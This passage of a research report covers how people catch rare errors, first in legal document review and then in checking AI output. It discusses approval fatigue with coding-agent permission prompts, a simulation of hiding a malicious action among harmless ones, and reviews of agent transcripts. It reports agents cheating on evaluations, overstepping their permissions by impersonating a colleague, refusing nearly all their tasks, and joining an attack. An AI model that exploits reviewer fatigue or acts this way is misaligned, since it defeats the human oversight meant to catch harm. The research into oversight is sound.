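Roitblat's figures don't establish what share of the responsive documents each team found. If the original lawyers were right, Team A found 49% and Team B 54%. But Oot, a co-author and senior Verizon lawyer, also ruled on the 1,487 documents on which the two teams disagreed. If his rulings and the teams' shared decisions were right, Team A found 77% and Team B 84%. This second method favors the teams because nobody checked the documents on which they agreed, so any responsive document that both missed was counted as non-responsive.

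By the second standard, the original 225 lawyers had found only 216 of 955 responsive documents, or 23%. They had marked less than 10% of the sample as responsive, so they may have missed many documents or used a narrower definition. OrcaTec (2011), a company where Roitblat worked, explains such differences with signal detection theory, in which reviewers can differ in how readily they call a document responsive (their criterion) as well as in how well they tell responsive documents from others (their discriminability).

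### Reading what software selects

In technology-assisted review, people judge a small part of the collection and software uses their judgments to classify or rank the rest. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compares this with ordinary reading, using a 2009 exercise run by the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, for documents that matched mock legal requests.

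A University of Waterloo team that included Cormack first searched for responsive documents and judged them. The team used those judgments to train software that ranked the remaining documents, and a person then judged the top-ranked ones at about 20 a minute. H5, a company that took on one request, wrote many very narrow queries and refined them by checking samples of the results.

Law students or professional reviewers also read a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. The teams could appeal any verdict, and a senior lawyer made the final decision. Grossman and Cormack measured both methods against these corrected verdicts, and estimated how well the reviewers would have done if they had read the entire collection.

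| Subject of the request | Hit rate, reading | Hit rate, software-assisted | Precision, reading | Precision, software-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 76% | 78% | 5% | 91% |
| Deals said to meet an accounting rule | 80% | 67% | 27% | 88% |
| Financial forecasts | 25% | 87% | 13% | 69% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 37% | 76% | 26% | 84% |
| Football and gambling on it | 79% | 76% | 89% | 91% |

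The software-assisted teams had much higher precision on average (85% against 32%), although they read no more than about 4% of the collection for any request. Their average hit rate was also higher (77% against 59%), but that difference was not statistically reliable.

The reviewers' 5% precision on commodity deals is another case of the base-rate problem that security analysts face. Only about 0.3% of the collection was responsive to that request. The published figures imply that the reviewers would have wrongly marked about 4% of the other documents as responsive, which comes to about 36,000 false alarms, compared with 1,900 hits.

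Rarity may also have contributed to the two low hit rates. According to the counts in Grossman and Cormack's *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (2012), responsive documents made up about 5% of the sample for financial forecasts and 3% for document destruction, compared with 13% for football and 29% for the accounting rule. But they also made up about 5% for commodity deals, where reviewers found three-quarters of them. The requests differed in subject and in who read the documents, so comparing only five of them can't isolate the effect of rarity. Responsive documents were even rarer in the full collection, and Grossman and Cormack suspect that reviewers would have missed even more there.

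The comparison shows what two good teams could do. Grossman and Cormack chose them from 11 because they seemed most likely to beat manual review. Grossman had also been the senior lawyer for the request about destroying documents. The software dates from 2009, long before today's language models.

Lawyers still disagree about whether people should read the documents that software selects before handing them over. Robert Keeling and colleagues reported in *Humans Against the Machines* (2020) that reading them first significantly improves the result. Grossman and Cormack (2021) responded that the article contains a serious error, and that this step raises precision but lowers the hit rate. Gronvall and Huber-Fliflet (2021), two of the article's authors, who advise law firms on such technology, then defended the article.

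The loss of hits follows from the procedure, because the reader can remove documents from the software's selection but can't add any that it missed. Suppose a collection holds 900 responsive documents, and software selects 1,000 documents, 700 of them responsive. A reader who recognises 80% of the responsive ones and wrongly keeps 10% of the others hands over 590 documents, 560 of them responsive. Precision rises from 70% to 95%, but the hit rate falls from 78% to 62%. A party might still prefer this if the unresponsive documents removed by the reader contained confidential advice.

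### When the yardstick is another reader

All these hit rates depend on someone's judgment about which documents were responsive. Lawyers can read the same email carefully and still disagree about whether it fits the request, whereas in baggage screening people can settle whether a bag contains a gun by opening it.

Errors in the judgments used to score reviewers matter most when signals are rare. Suppose a collection of 100,000 documents contains 1,000 responsive ones, and researchers treat one reviewer's judgments as correct. That reviewer finds 700 of the 1,000 and wrongly marks 2% of the other 99,000 as responsive, so 2,680 documents are marked responsive in total. A flawless reader would then appear to have a hit rate of only 26% (700 of 2,680) and a precision of 70% (700 of 1,000).

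Ellen Voorhees compared professional assessors' verdicts in an earlier TREC exercise and found overlaps of 42% to 49%. She concluded in 2000 that no search system could in practice do better than 65% on both hit rate and precision, because people agreed with each other only that well. Cormack and Grossman (2017) reply that systems have since scored well above that level. They want researchers to treat human verdicts as fallible measurements, not as the truth.

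Systems can score above the supposed limit when they are graded against something more accurate than one person's first reading. Roitblat and colleagues recount that in the 2008 TREC exercise, a senior lawyer's rulings on appeals raised one team's measured hit rate by 47%, to 62%, although the team had found no more documents. Appeals don't correct every error. If the reviewers and the teams all missed a document, nobody appealed, and every team's measured hit rate came out too high.

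### Inattention or a different opinion

If most disagreements are matters of opinion, many of these misses are not errors. Grossman and Cormack examined this in 2011 by reading 211 documents that professional reviewers had missed in the requests about football and document destruction.

They judged that 65% were plain errors. In one case, the reviewer had cleared an email whose sender planned to spend the morning shredding. In another 31%, the reviewer had interpreted the request differently from the senior lawyer. For example, the senior lawyer counted automatic warnings that told employees to delete messages from a full mailbox. Only 4% were debatable, such as whether a passing joke about Monday night football counted.

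Grossman and Cormack note that a plain error may come from inattention, but that the reviewer may also have skipped part of the document, misunderstood it or pressed the wrong key. They also knew that a senior lawyer had already ruled each of these documents responsive, which could have made the errors look more obvious.

In 2012 they extended the analysis to all seven requests in the exercise and included documents that reviewers had wrongly marked as responsive. They found the senior lawyer clearly right in nearly 90% of the reversed verdicts and clearly wrong in about 5%. They had expected most of the reversed verdicts to be debatable, but only about 5% were.

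Even the person who sets the standard can be inconsistent. Cormack had disagreed with ten of Grossman's rulings on document destruction or thought them debatable. When she judged those ten documents again without seeing her earlier rulings, she repeated five rulings, reversed three and called two documents arguable. These were the most contested documents, so she was surely more consistent on the rest. Blair and Maron's lawyers were almost perfectly consistent when they unknowingly judged the same sets of documents more than once.

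Other researchers think the line between relevant and irrelevant documents is itself unclear. The blog e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012) describes a study by Webber, Chandar and Carterette, who found that disagreement depended strongly on how highly search systems had ranked a document. Purely random slips would not produce this pattern, which suggests that some documents are harder to classify than others. But even a hard document can have a correct classification, so the finding does not prove that the line is unclear.

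Grossman and Cormack illustrated this with a game. They showed 25 T shapes to 11 lawyers, judges and other specialists in electronic discovery, and asked which were taller than they were wide. Some pairs of players agreed on only 12% of the shapes, and individual accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%. Yet height and width differed by more than 5% in every shape, so the players could have found the right answers with a ruler. Low agreement is therefore weak evidence that there is no right answer, though lawyers can't measure whether a document fits a vague request.

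A firm could show reviewers some documents twice, as Wolfe and colleagues did with displays of letters, to help tell the two kinds of miss apart. Reviewers who missed a document through inattention would often catch it the second time, while those who understood the request differently would probably miss it again. More breaks or a second reading might reduce lapses of attention, but reviewers who misunderstand the request need clearer instructions and worked examples.

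### Sampling the discarded pile

Lawyers can check for misses with an elusion test, in which someone reads a random sample of the documents that the review discarded. Suppose the review discarded 100,000 documents, and a checker reads 1,500 of them and finds nothing responsive. If p is the share of discarded documents that are responsive, a checker who never misses anything has a (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰ chance of finding none. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/1,500, or 0.2%, so the 95% upper bound is about 200 responsive documents among the 100,000.

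Checkers also miss responsive documents. If this one recognises only 60% of those in the sample, the bound on the share rises from 0.2% to 0.2% ÷ 0.6, or about 0.33%, which is about 333 documents.

A low share of responsive documents in the discarded pile doesn't guarantee a high hit rate. If the review found 800 responsive documents and left 200 behind, its hit rate was 80%. If it found only 50 and left 200 behind, the hit rate was 20%, even though the elusion test gave the same result. The bound on missed documents has to be compared with the number of responsive documents the review found.

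The same reasoning shows how large a sample must be to have a good chance of revealing a problem. Each document in the sample produces a find only if it is responsive, which has probability p, and the checker recognises it, which has probability h. The chance of a find is ph per document, so the chance of no finds in n documents is (1 − ph)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of at least one find:

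n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − ph)

| Responsive share of the pile | Sample if the checker finds all | Sample if the checker finds 60% | Sample if the checker finds 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 298 | 498 | 747 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 4,991 | 7,488 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 49,927 | 74,892 |

The formula applies when the collection is much larger than the sample. A checker who finds 40% of responsive documents must read 2.5 times as many documents as one who finds them all. Volunteers in the 2008 TREC exercise judged about 21.5 documents an hour. At that rate, one volunteer would need nearly 350 hours to review a sample of 7,488. A checker who goes faster to save time may find a smaller share of the responsive documents and so need an even larger sample.

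The auditor needs to estimate h, because assuming it is 100% makes any sample look more reassuring than it is. Seeded documents can supply an estimate if they resemble the ones the review is likely to have missed. The hit rate from the main review may be too high, because responsive documents are rarer in the discarded pile.

An elusion test can expose the kind of failure Blair and Maron found. Suppose 400 of their 40,000 documents were relevant to a request and the lawyers had found 80. A random sample of 1,500 of the remaining documents would contain about 12 relevant ones. But if the checker shares the reviewers' mistaken idea of what counts as relevant, the checker will overlook nearly all the affected documents too, and even a very large sample will seem to contain none. At least one checker should therefore work from the original request without seeing how the reviewers interpreted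 it, and a senior lawyer should settle any disagreements.

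## Checking AI work that is usually right

Reviewers increasingly check work done by AI systems, such as a suggested diagnosis, a figure copied from a report or a piece of code. The signal is an error in that work. Accepting an error is a miss, and rejecting correct work is a false alarm. Errors may be rare, and rarity alone makes people miss a larger share of them (the low-prevalence effect). Reviewers also see the AI's answer before forming their own.

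Relying on a machine's answer instead of checking it is called automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation. Complacency is when people monitor a machine too little because it has usually been reliable. In their 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated the two as overlapping and explained both by what people pay attention to.

People make a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and an omission error when they overlook a problem the machine did not flag. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* links both errors to people treating a machine's output as more authoritative than other evidence.

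### Wrong suggestions to radiologists

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, making the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

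| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect was smaller for more experienced radiologists, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The effect is measured against correct suggestions rather than unaided reading. For example, if an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% correctly without help, correct suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time in the main set, so rarity can't explain why the radiologists missed the errors.

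*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did compare readers with their own unaided work. Nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the software wrongly marked a harmless scan, inexperienced readers called it unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each group made only 30 readings per condition, so this is weak evidence that long experience protects readers from being misled by the software.

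The effect also seems to depend on who does the checking and why. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.

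### Checking figures copied from tables

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure "according to the AI", and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the AI figures themselves and modelled the errors on those that language models make in this task.

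People caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, such as the previous year's. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules about which emissions count, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. In one table, the suggestion was correct, but recognizing this took similar knowledge, and only 21% of people judged it correctly. Lack of knowledge evidently caused both misses and false alarms, and looking harder would have done little to prevent either.

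Everyone in the experiment worked with suggestions, so Beck and colleagues can't tell how many of the conceptual errors people would have made unaided, or how far the suggestions misled them.

Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer wrong figures than the others did, but also fewer correct ones. In signal detection terms, the extra work raised their criterion for rejecting a figure. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher in the raw results (68% compared with 66%) and no different in a fuller statistical model, though Beck and colleagues stress the errors that went uncorrected. Where missed errors could do serious harm, the researchers suggest having one person judge the figures and another correct them.

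A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitude to AI. Those who were wary of it caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Their wariness was an advantage in this test because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. A hypothetical sceptic who catches 70% of errors and rejects 40% of correct figures would judge 66% of those seven suggestions correctly, while a more trusting person who catches 60% and rejects 30% would judge 64% correctly. If only one suggestion in 100 were wrong, the sceptic would still catch more errors, but would judge 60% of suggestions correctly, compared with 70% for the trusting person.

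Starting with three correct suggestions rather than three wrong ones made no difference to participants' later judgments. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no reliable effect either. But the task took about nine minutes, which is too short to show how hundreds of correct suggestions affect someone's trust.

AI can also make people better at checking documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports on people who checked whether debt claims met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not answered the claim. With an AI assistant, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and roughly half as many about the debtor's address and the date of the last payment. They also worked faster. Precision rose, with no sign that the hit rate fell.

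Such gains are compatible with automation bias. If an AI system is right 95% of the time and a person working alone is right 85% of the time, the person can improve to 95% by accepting everything, but will then catch none of the system's errors. Radiologists in the MASAI trial also had a higher hit rate with mammography software, but that result doesn't measure how often they noticed when the software was wrong.

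### A strict grade from a machine

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) isolated the effect of telling reviewers that work came from an AI. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list stated which of the student's five answers were correct, so any teacher could work out the fair grade, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the 5, and the other half read that an algorithm had. Each teacher then gave a grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

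| Proposed grade of 5 | Fair grade | Average distance, colleague's grade | Average distance, algorithm's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too generous | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the grade was too harsh, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%, compared with a colleague's name, after adjustment for differences between the teachers (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the grade was too generous, the label had no reliable effect.

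Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the teachers as less likely to correct a harsh AI grade. But the 22% is not a miss rate, because a teacher who raised the 5 to a 7 had noticed the error and still ended up one point away from the fair grade.

Goulas and colleagues think teachers see a strict machine as competent, so they correct less of its harshness. In their analysis, the teachers' opinion of the grader's ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect. However, the teachers gave those opinions after grading and may have adjusted them to fit what they had just done. They also rated the colleague as more able than the algorithm in both cases, which fits the explanation poorly.

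The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The researchers advise caution about these differences because some of the groups' confidence intervals overlap with those of the other teachers. Each teacher did only one exercise, so neither fatigue nor the rarity of errors could have contributed to the main result.

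### Code that passes its tests

People who check an AI agent's software can't just compare it with a list of correct answers. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people using a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on request, for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and had an obvious fault that made an automatic check fail in two others. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but didn't do what the task required. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

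One silent defect was in code that added up members' charges and ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a total other than zero. Nine of the 12 people given this task fixed it. In another task, the code merged classes that ran back to back in the same room, and only one person in 12 fixed that defect.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had usable results. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded.

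Few of the failures came from doing nothing. The researchers traced what each participant had done before handing in the code.

| How far the participant got | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, such as rerunning the example supplied | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
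| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

About four-fifths of these failures resemble a radiologist's search errors, because the participant never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Some general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code, looked like oversight but tested nothing in particular.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. People who found a defect also needed time to repair it, so the difference doesn't mean that five more minutes of checking would have caught the missed defects. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

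After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, compared with 10 of 36 before. They did extra checks about as often as in the first round, but the checks exposed the defect more often, and participants more often understood what they saw. Practice may explain part of the gain. One participant also said the results made them suspect a trap, which people rarely do in ordinary work.

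An obvious failure may briefly make people more alert. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). But the first figure comes from 12 people and the second from six. If the 11 tasks had been independent, the 95% interval around 9% would run from about 2% to 38%.

The simplest explanation, that a visible failure sharpens attention for a while, also doesn't account for a rate as low as 9%. People who had not yet seen a visible failure in the round fixed 39% of the silent defects, so performance should have returned to about 39% once the effect wore off. A correct task might have restored more trust than the failure had removed, or chance and differences between the tasks might have exaggerated the drop. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

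Eye movements did not reliably predict who would find a defect. Across all participants, people fixated less often per minute on tasks where they succeeded, but the 16 who succeeded once and failed once fixated more often when they succeeded. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish successes from failures either, but the proportion of time spent not typing did. It was 62% on successful tasks and 43% on the others, and people may have used the extra time to read or think.

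The study used six short tasks rather than a long monitoring shift, so it can't show a vigilance decrement. Errors were also common, since the agent's first version was faulty in four of the six tasks. Professionals who use a more reliable agent on their own software have more at stake and know the code better, but may also have less reason to expect a defect.

### The price of careful checking

One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that employers will find it harder to overcome this attitude as AI improves. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, they argue that the pay needed to keep reviewers careful rises steeply because reviewers have to put effort into checking work that is almost always correct.

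*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) puts this into symbols. The AI makes an error with probability p. A person who puts in effort e catches the error with probability q(e), and bears a cost c(e) for that effort. The final work is then wrong with probability

p × (1 − q(e))

Someone who makes no effort can submit the AI's output unchanged and will still be right with probability 1 − p.

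A simplified example shows how the price rises. Suppose a careful check costs the worker £1 of effort and catches 80% of errors. The employer can't see whether the worker has checked, and pays a bonus B whenever the final work is right. Checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by 0.8p, so it is worth the worker's while only if

B ≥ £1 ÷ (0.8p)

Suppose also that every error that gets through costs the employer £10,000.

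| AI error rate | Average loss that one check prevents | Bonus needed per item |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £800 | £12.50 |
| 1% | £80 | £125 |
| 0.1% | £8 | £1,250 |

The check prevents more than £1 of losses in every row, so it is worth doing. But the employer pays the bonus on almost every item, and at error rates of 1% and below the bonus costs more than the check saves. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a rational manager might put off adopting the better AI, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. They see more promise in AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks, because people then know which tasks to check.

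The problem arises only under some payment schemes. A fine of £1,250 for each missed error would motivate the worker as well as the bonus does. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would cost a careful worker only £0.25 per item on average, but few people would take a job on those terms. The employer could instead plant errors in 5% of items and pay £25 for each one caught. A careful check would then earn the worker £1 on average, however rare the real errors were. The employer would also have to penalise false alarms, or a worker could collect the money by rejecting everything.

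Other economists have reached related conclusions. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a model by Lu and Tomlin in which managers may put less effort into forecasting once they have a machine's prediction. In another model, by Guan and colleagues, the most accurate machine doesn't always produce the best joint result, because people change their behavior in response to it.

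These models all describe how people would weigh effort against reward, and experiments give them mixed support. The bonus for checking emissions figures had no effect, although it was small and only a tenth of participants could win it. In Bergum and Lehr's test with lamps, payment for detected signals helped only for the first 20 minutes. An employer who is willing to pay for careful checking may therefore still not get it.

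### Approving an agent's next step

Some coding agents ask the user's permission before they run a command or change a file. The user can then judge each action before it happens, while someone who reads the records after a run can only find out what went wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that repeated approvals lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

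Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly all of its permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. Yet *Let the Agent Do It?* also reports a survey of software practitioners in which 47.7% believed that they read permission requests carefully.

A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers miss anything, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Measuring the miss rate requires commands known to be dangerous. Anthropic has run such a test, according to the blog of the software company Hyrax. Testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 of them (89%).

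Users refuse 3% of all requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, their d′ was about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, which would mean they were poor at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones and very reluctant to refuse. This estimate is rough because the 3% and the testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands come from different settings.

The testers' hit rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That looks like approval fatigue, but we would need false alarm rates at both points to tell whether the testers became worse at distinguishing good requests from bad ones or simply more willing to approve. Long sessions may also have involved different people or harder commands. Anthropic used its comparison of the classifier with manual review to justify making the classifier the default, so an independent replication would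 be valuable.

Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. That may be right, but users who see no danger in a plan can still reject it because they want something different.

More careful reading would not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not give the user enough information. A request to run a script called setup.py, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. (A report could fall into both groups.)

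Users can turn on automatic approval and still watch the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved their attention from single commands to the overall direction of the work, though the data don't show whether these users stopped the dangerous actions.

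In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) expect the problem to get worse with use because, they argue, people who delegate work to agents lose the skill and awareness of detail needed to judge it. They want agents to pause at strategic points and employers to rotate overseers and train them to recognise fatigue. Their position paper doesn't test these remedies. In the coding experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were no worse at finding defects than people who rarely did, but 36 participants are too few to rule out a gradual loss of skill.

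### When asking more often is less safe

If every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, asking about harmless actions makes the dangerous ones more likely to slip through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation of this trade-off. A language model scores the risk of each of 125 agent actions, and every action above a chosen score goes to a simulated human reviewer. The rest go ahead automatically. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer recognises a dangerous action with probability

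r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews that the reviewer can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points with each further request until the hit rate reaches 20% at the 65th.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
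|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest setting lies between sending the reviewer so few actions that dangerous ones get through and sending so many that the reviewer is exhausted. An attacker could exploit a cautious setting by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With C = 25 and software that sends the reviewer 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the software sends only 26%, the attack fails with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

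No people took part in this work. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and says the result follows from that assumption. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh and can recover during breaks, but the formula includes neither effect. English mammogram readers showed no reliable fall in hit rate over 200 cases, so 25 or 50 requests can't be taken as a human limit. The testers who stopped fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests fit the model better, but their hit rate began at about 17%, while the model assumes a perfect start.

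Judgments about what counts as dangerous also differ. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. A measured miss rate therefore depends partly on whose judgment sets the standard, as it does when lawyers decide which documents are responsive.

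Sending reviewers fewer harmless requests can reduce fatigue. It also makes dangerous requests a larger share of those that remain, which should make reviewers readier to refuse one even if they never tire. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could vary the share of dangerous requests while keeping the total number constant, then vary the total while keeping the share constant.

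## Reading the transcripts and logs of AI agents

People who review an agent's work after a run must find any harmful action among everything else in the transcript.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the structure of a typical transcript in a case study of 6,390 transcripts from cybersecurity tests. The transcript opens with the agent's general instructions and its task. The agent then writes a message, which may contain private reasoning, a comment and a command. The next message contains the command's output, such as a list of files or an error, and the agent responds with another command. This continues until the agent solves the task or uses up its allowance of text. Most of the transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and many ran to more than 10,000 words. One model left more than three-quarters of its comments empty, so a reader who couldn't see its private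 reasoning would have to work out its purpose from the commands.

The most important action in an agent's log can look routine. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a project was stored, then copy the project and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The log has 201 events, but only the new account name and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Renaming an account is ordinary administration and no error message followed, so a reader would notice the problem only by remembering that the task gave the agent no permission to edit accounts.

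Wang and colleagues also analysed 95 failed runs from public collections. The fault typically entered 18% of the way through a run, and the visible failure came much later. In 37 of 88 runs, they placed the fault earlier than the step that human annotators had marked as decisive. The annotators were looking for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure rather than the first deviation, so the difference doesn't mean they were wrong. An AI model did all the reading for the new analysis, so the analysis provides no evidence about human readers. Wang and colleagues left out seven logs longer than 200,000 characters because they thought no person or model could read them in one pass.

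### Scoring a run, finding cheating and reconstructing an incident

Evaluators often read transcripts to check whether a test score reflects what an agent can do. AISI noticed that about 30% of one model's transcripts were some 800 messages long, and that 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. It could not tell whether the model could solve those tasks, because the model hadn't tried. A fault this common is easy to find, since five transcripts drawn at random from that model have an 83% chance of including at least one that shows it. Other faults leave less evidence, and according to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), evaluators almost always need the transcripts to confirm that an agent's tools stayed available throughout a test.

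An agent may need only one or two commands to cheat. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, counts an agent as cheating if it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. Someone reading the transcript therefore has to know the rules and, ideally, the intended solution. The rules can be unclear. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test that barred agents from looking up further information about a software weakness, although staff thought it reasonable to download the software's source code. Clearer rules reduced false alarms from the AI systems that CAISI uses to review transcripts. Lawyers have the same difficulty when they disagree about what a document request covers.

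People who read transcripts after an incident already know that something happened and have to work out how. The signals they look for may be common. For example, about 700 of the 1,200 agents that shared an unauthorised message board in July 2026 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In such a case, rarity is less of a problem than having to connect events across many transcripts. Readers who manage this might still have missed the same events in a routine review.

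### Choosing what to read

Evaluators seldom read everything. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other institutions, recommends sampling transcripts of different lengths and scores, and including more from rare but important categories. It also suggests looking at runs that succeeded after suspiciously few steps. A reader can cover more transcripts by looking at only the start and end of some of them, but this could miss many faults of the kind Wang and colleagues describe, since 18% of the way through an 800-message transcript is around message 144.

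In AISI's case study, staff first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks. They then counted messages, searched for phrases and had a language model label comments from some of the transcripts. AISI acknowledges that the readers had no fixed list of features to record, and that the sample can't be used to put a statistical limit on how common a problem was.

Searching for phrases misses behaviour that is worded differently, as Blair and Maron found in legal searches. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals with words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but the agents refused in many other ways. They then wrote instructions for an AI scanner, a language model that classifies each transcript. On 400 samples, its F1 score for detecting refusals, which combines the hit rate and precision, was 0.998 out of 1. A single researcher had labelled the samples, on the grounds that refusals are fairly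 objective, so the score measures agreement with one person about an easily recognised behaviour. For more subjective judgments, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several readers who haven't seen the scanner's verdicts and measuring how well those readers agree.

Results also depend on which model does the scanning. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) tested three models on finding inconsistent reasoning. One often failed to produce a usable answer, and many rounds of revision did not produce satisfactory results until the researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators who change the model therefore have to validate the scanner again.

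CAISI uses AI reviewers to search transcripts for cheating because reading by hand takes too long and spot checks can miss rare behaviour. While developing the system, it deliberately made the AI reviewers flag too much, then had people check what they flagged. Three models now score each transcript, and CAISI (2025) reports detections whose average score reaches a threshold. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's mistakes, but the average may fall below the threshold when only one model detects real cheating.

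### METR's reviews for cheating

METR (2025) built a collection of 10,919 transcripts to test AI reviewers. Contractors and METR staff checked 2,690 of them and confirmed that 1,676 contained a behaviour of interest and 1,014 did not. METR presumed the other 8,229 were harmless and estimated that 6% of those labels, or about 490, were wrong.

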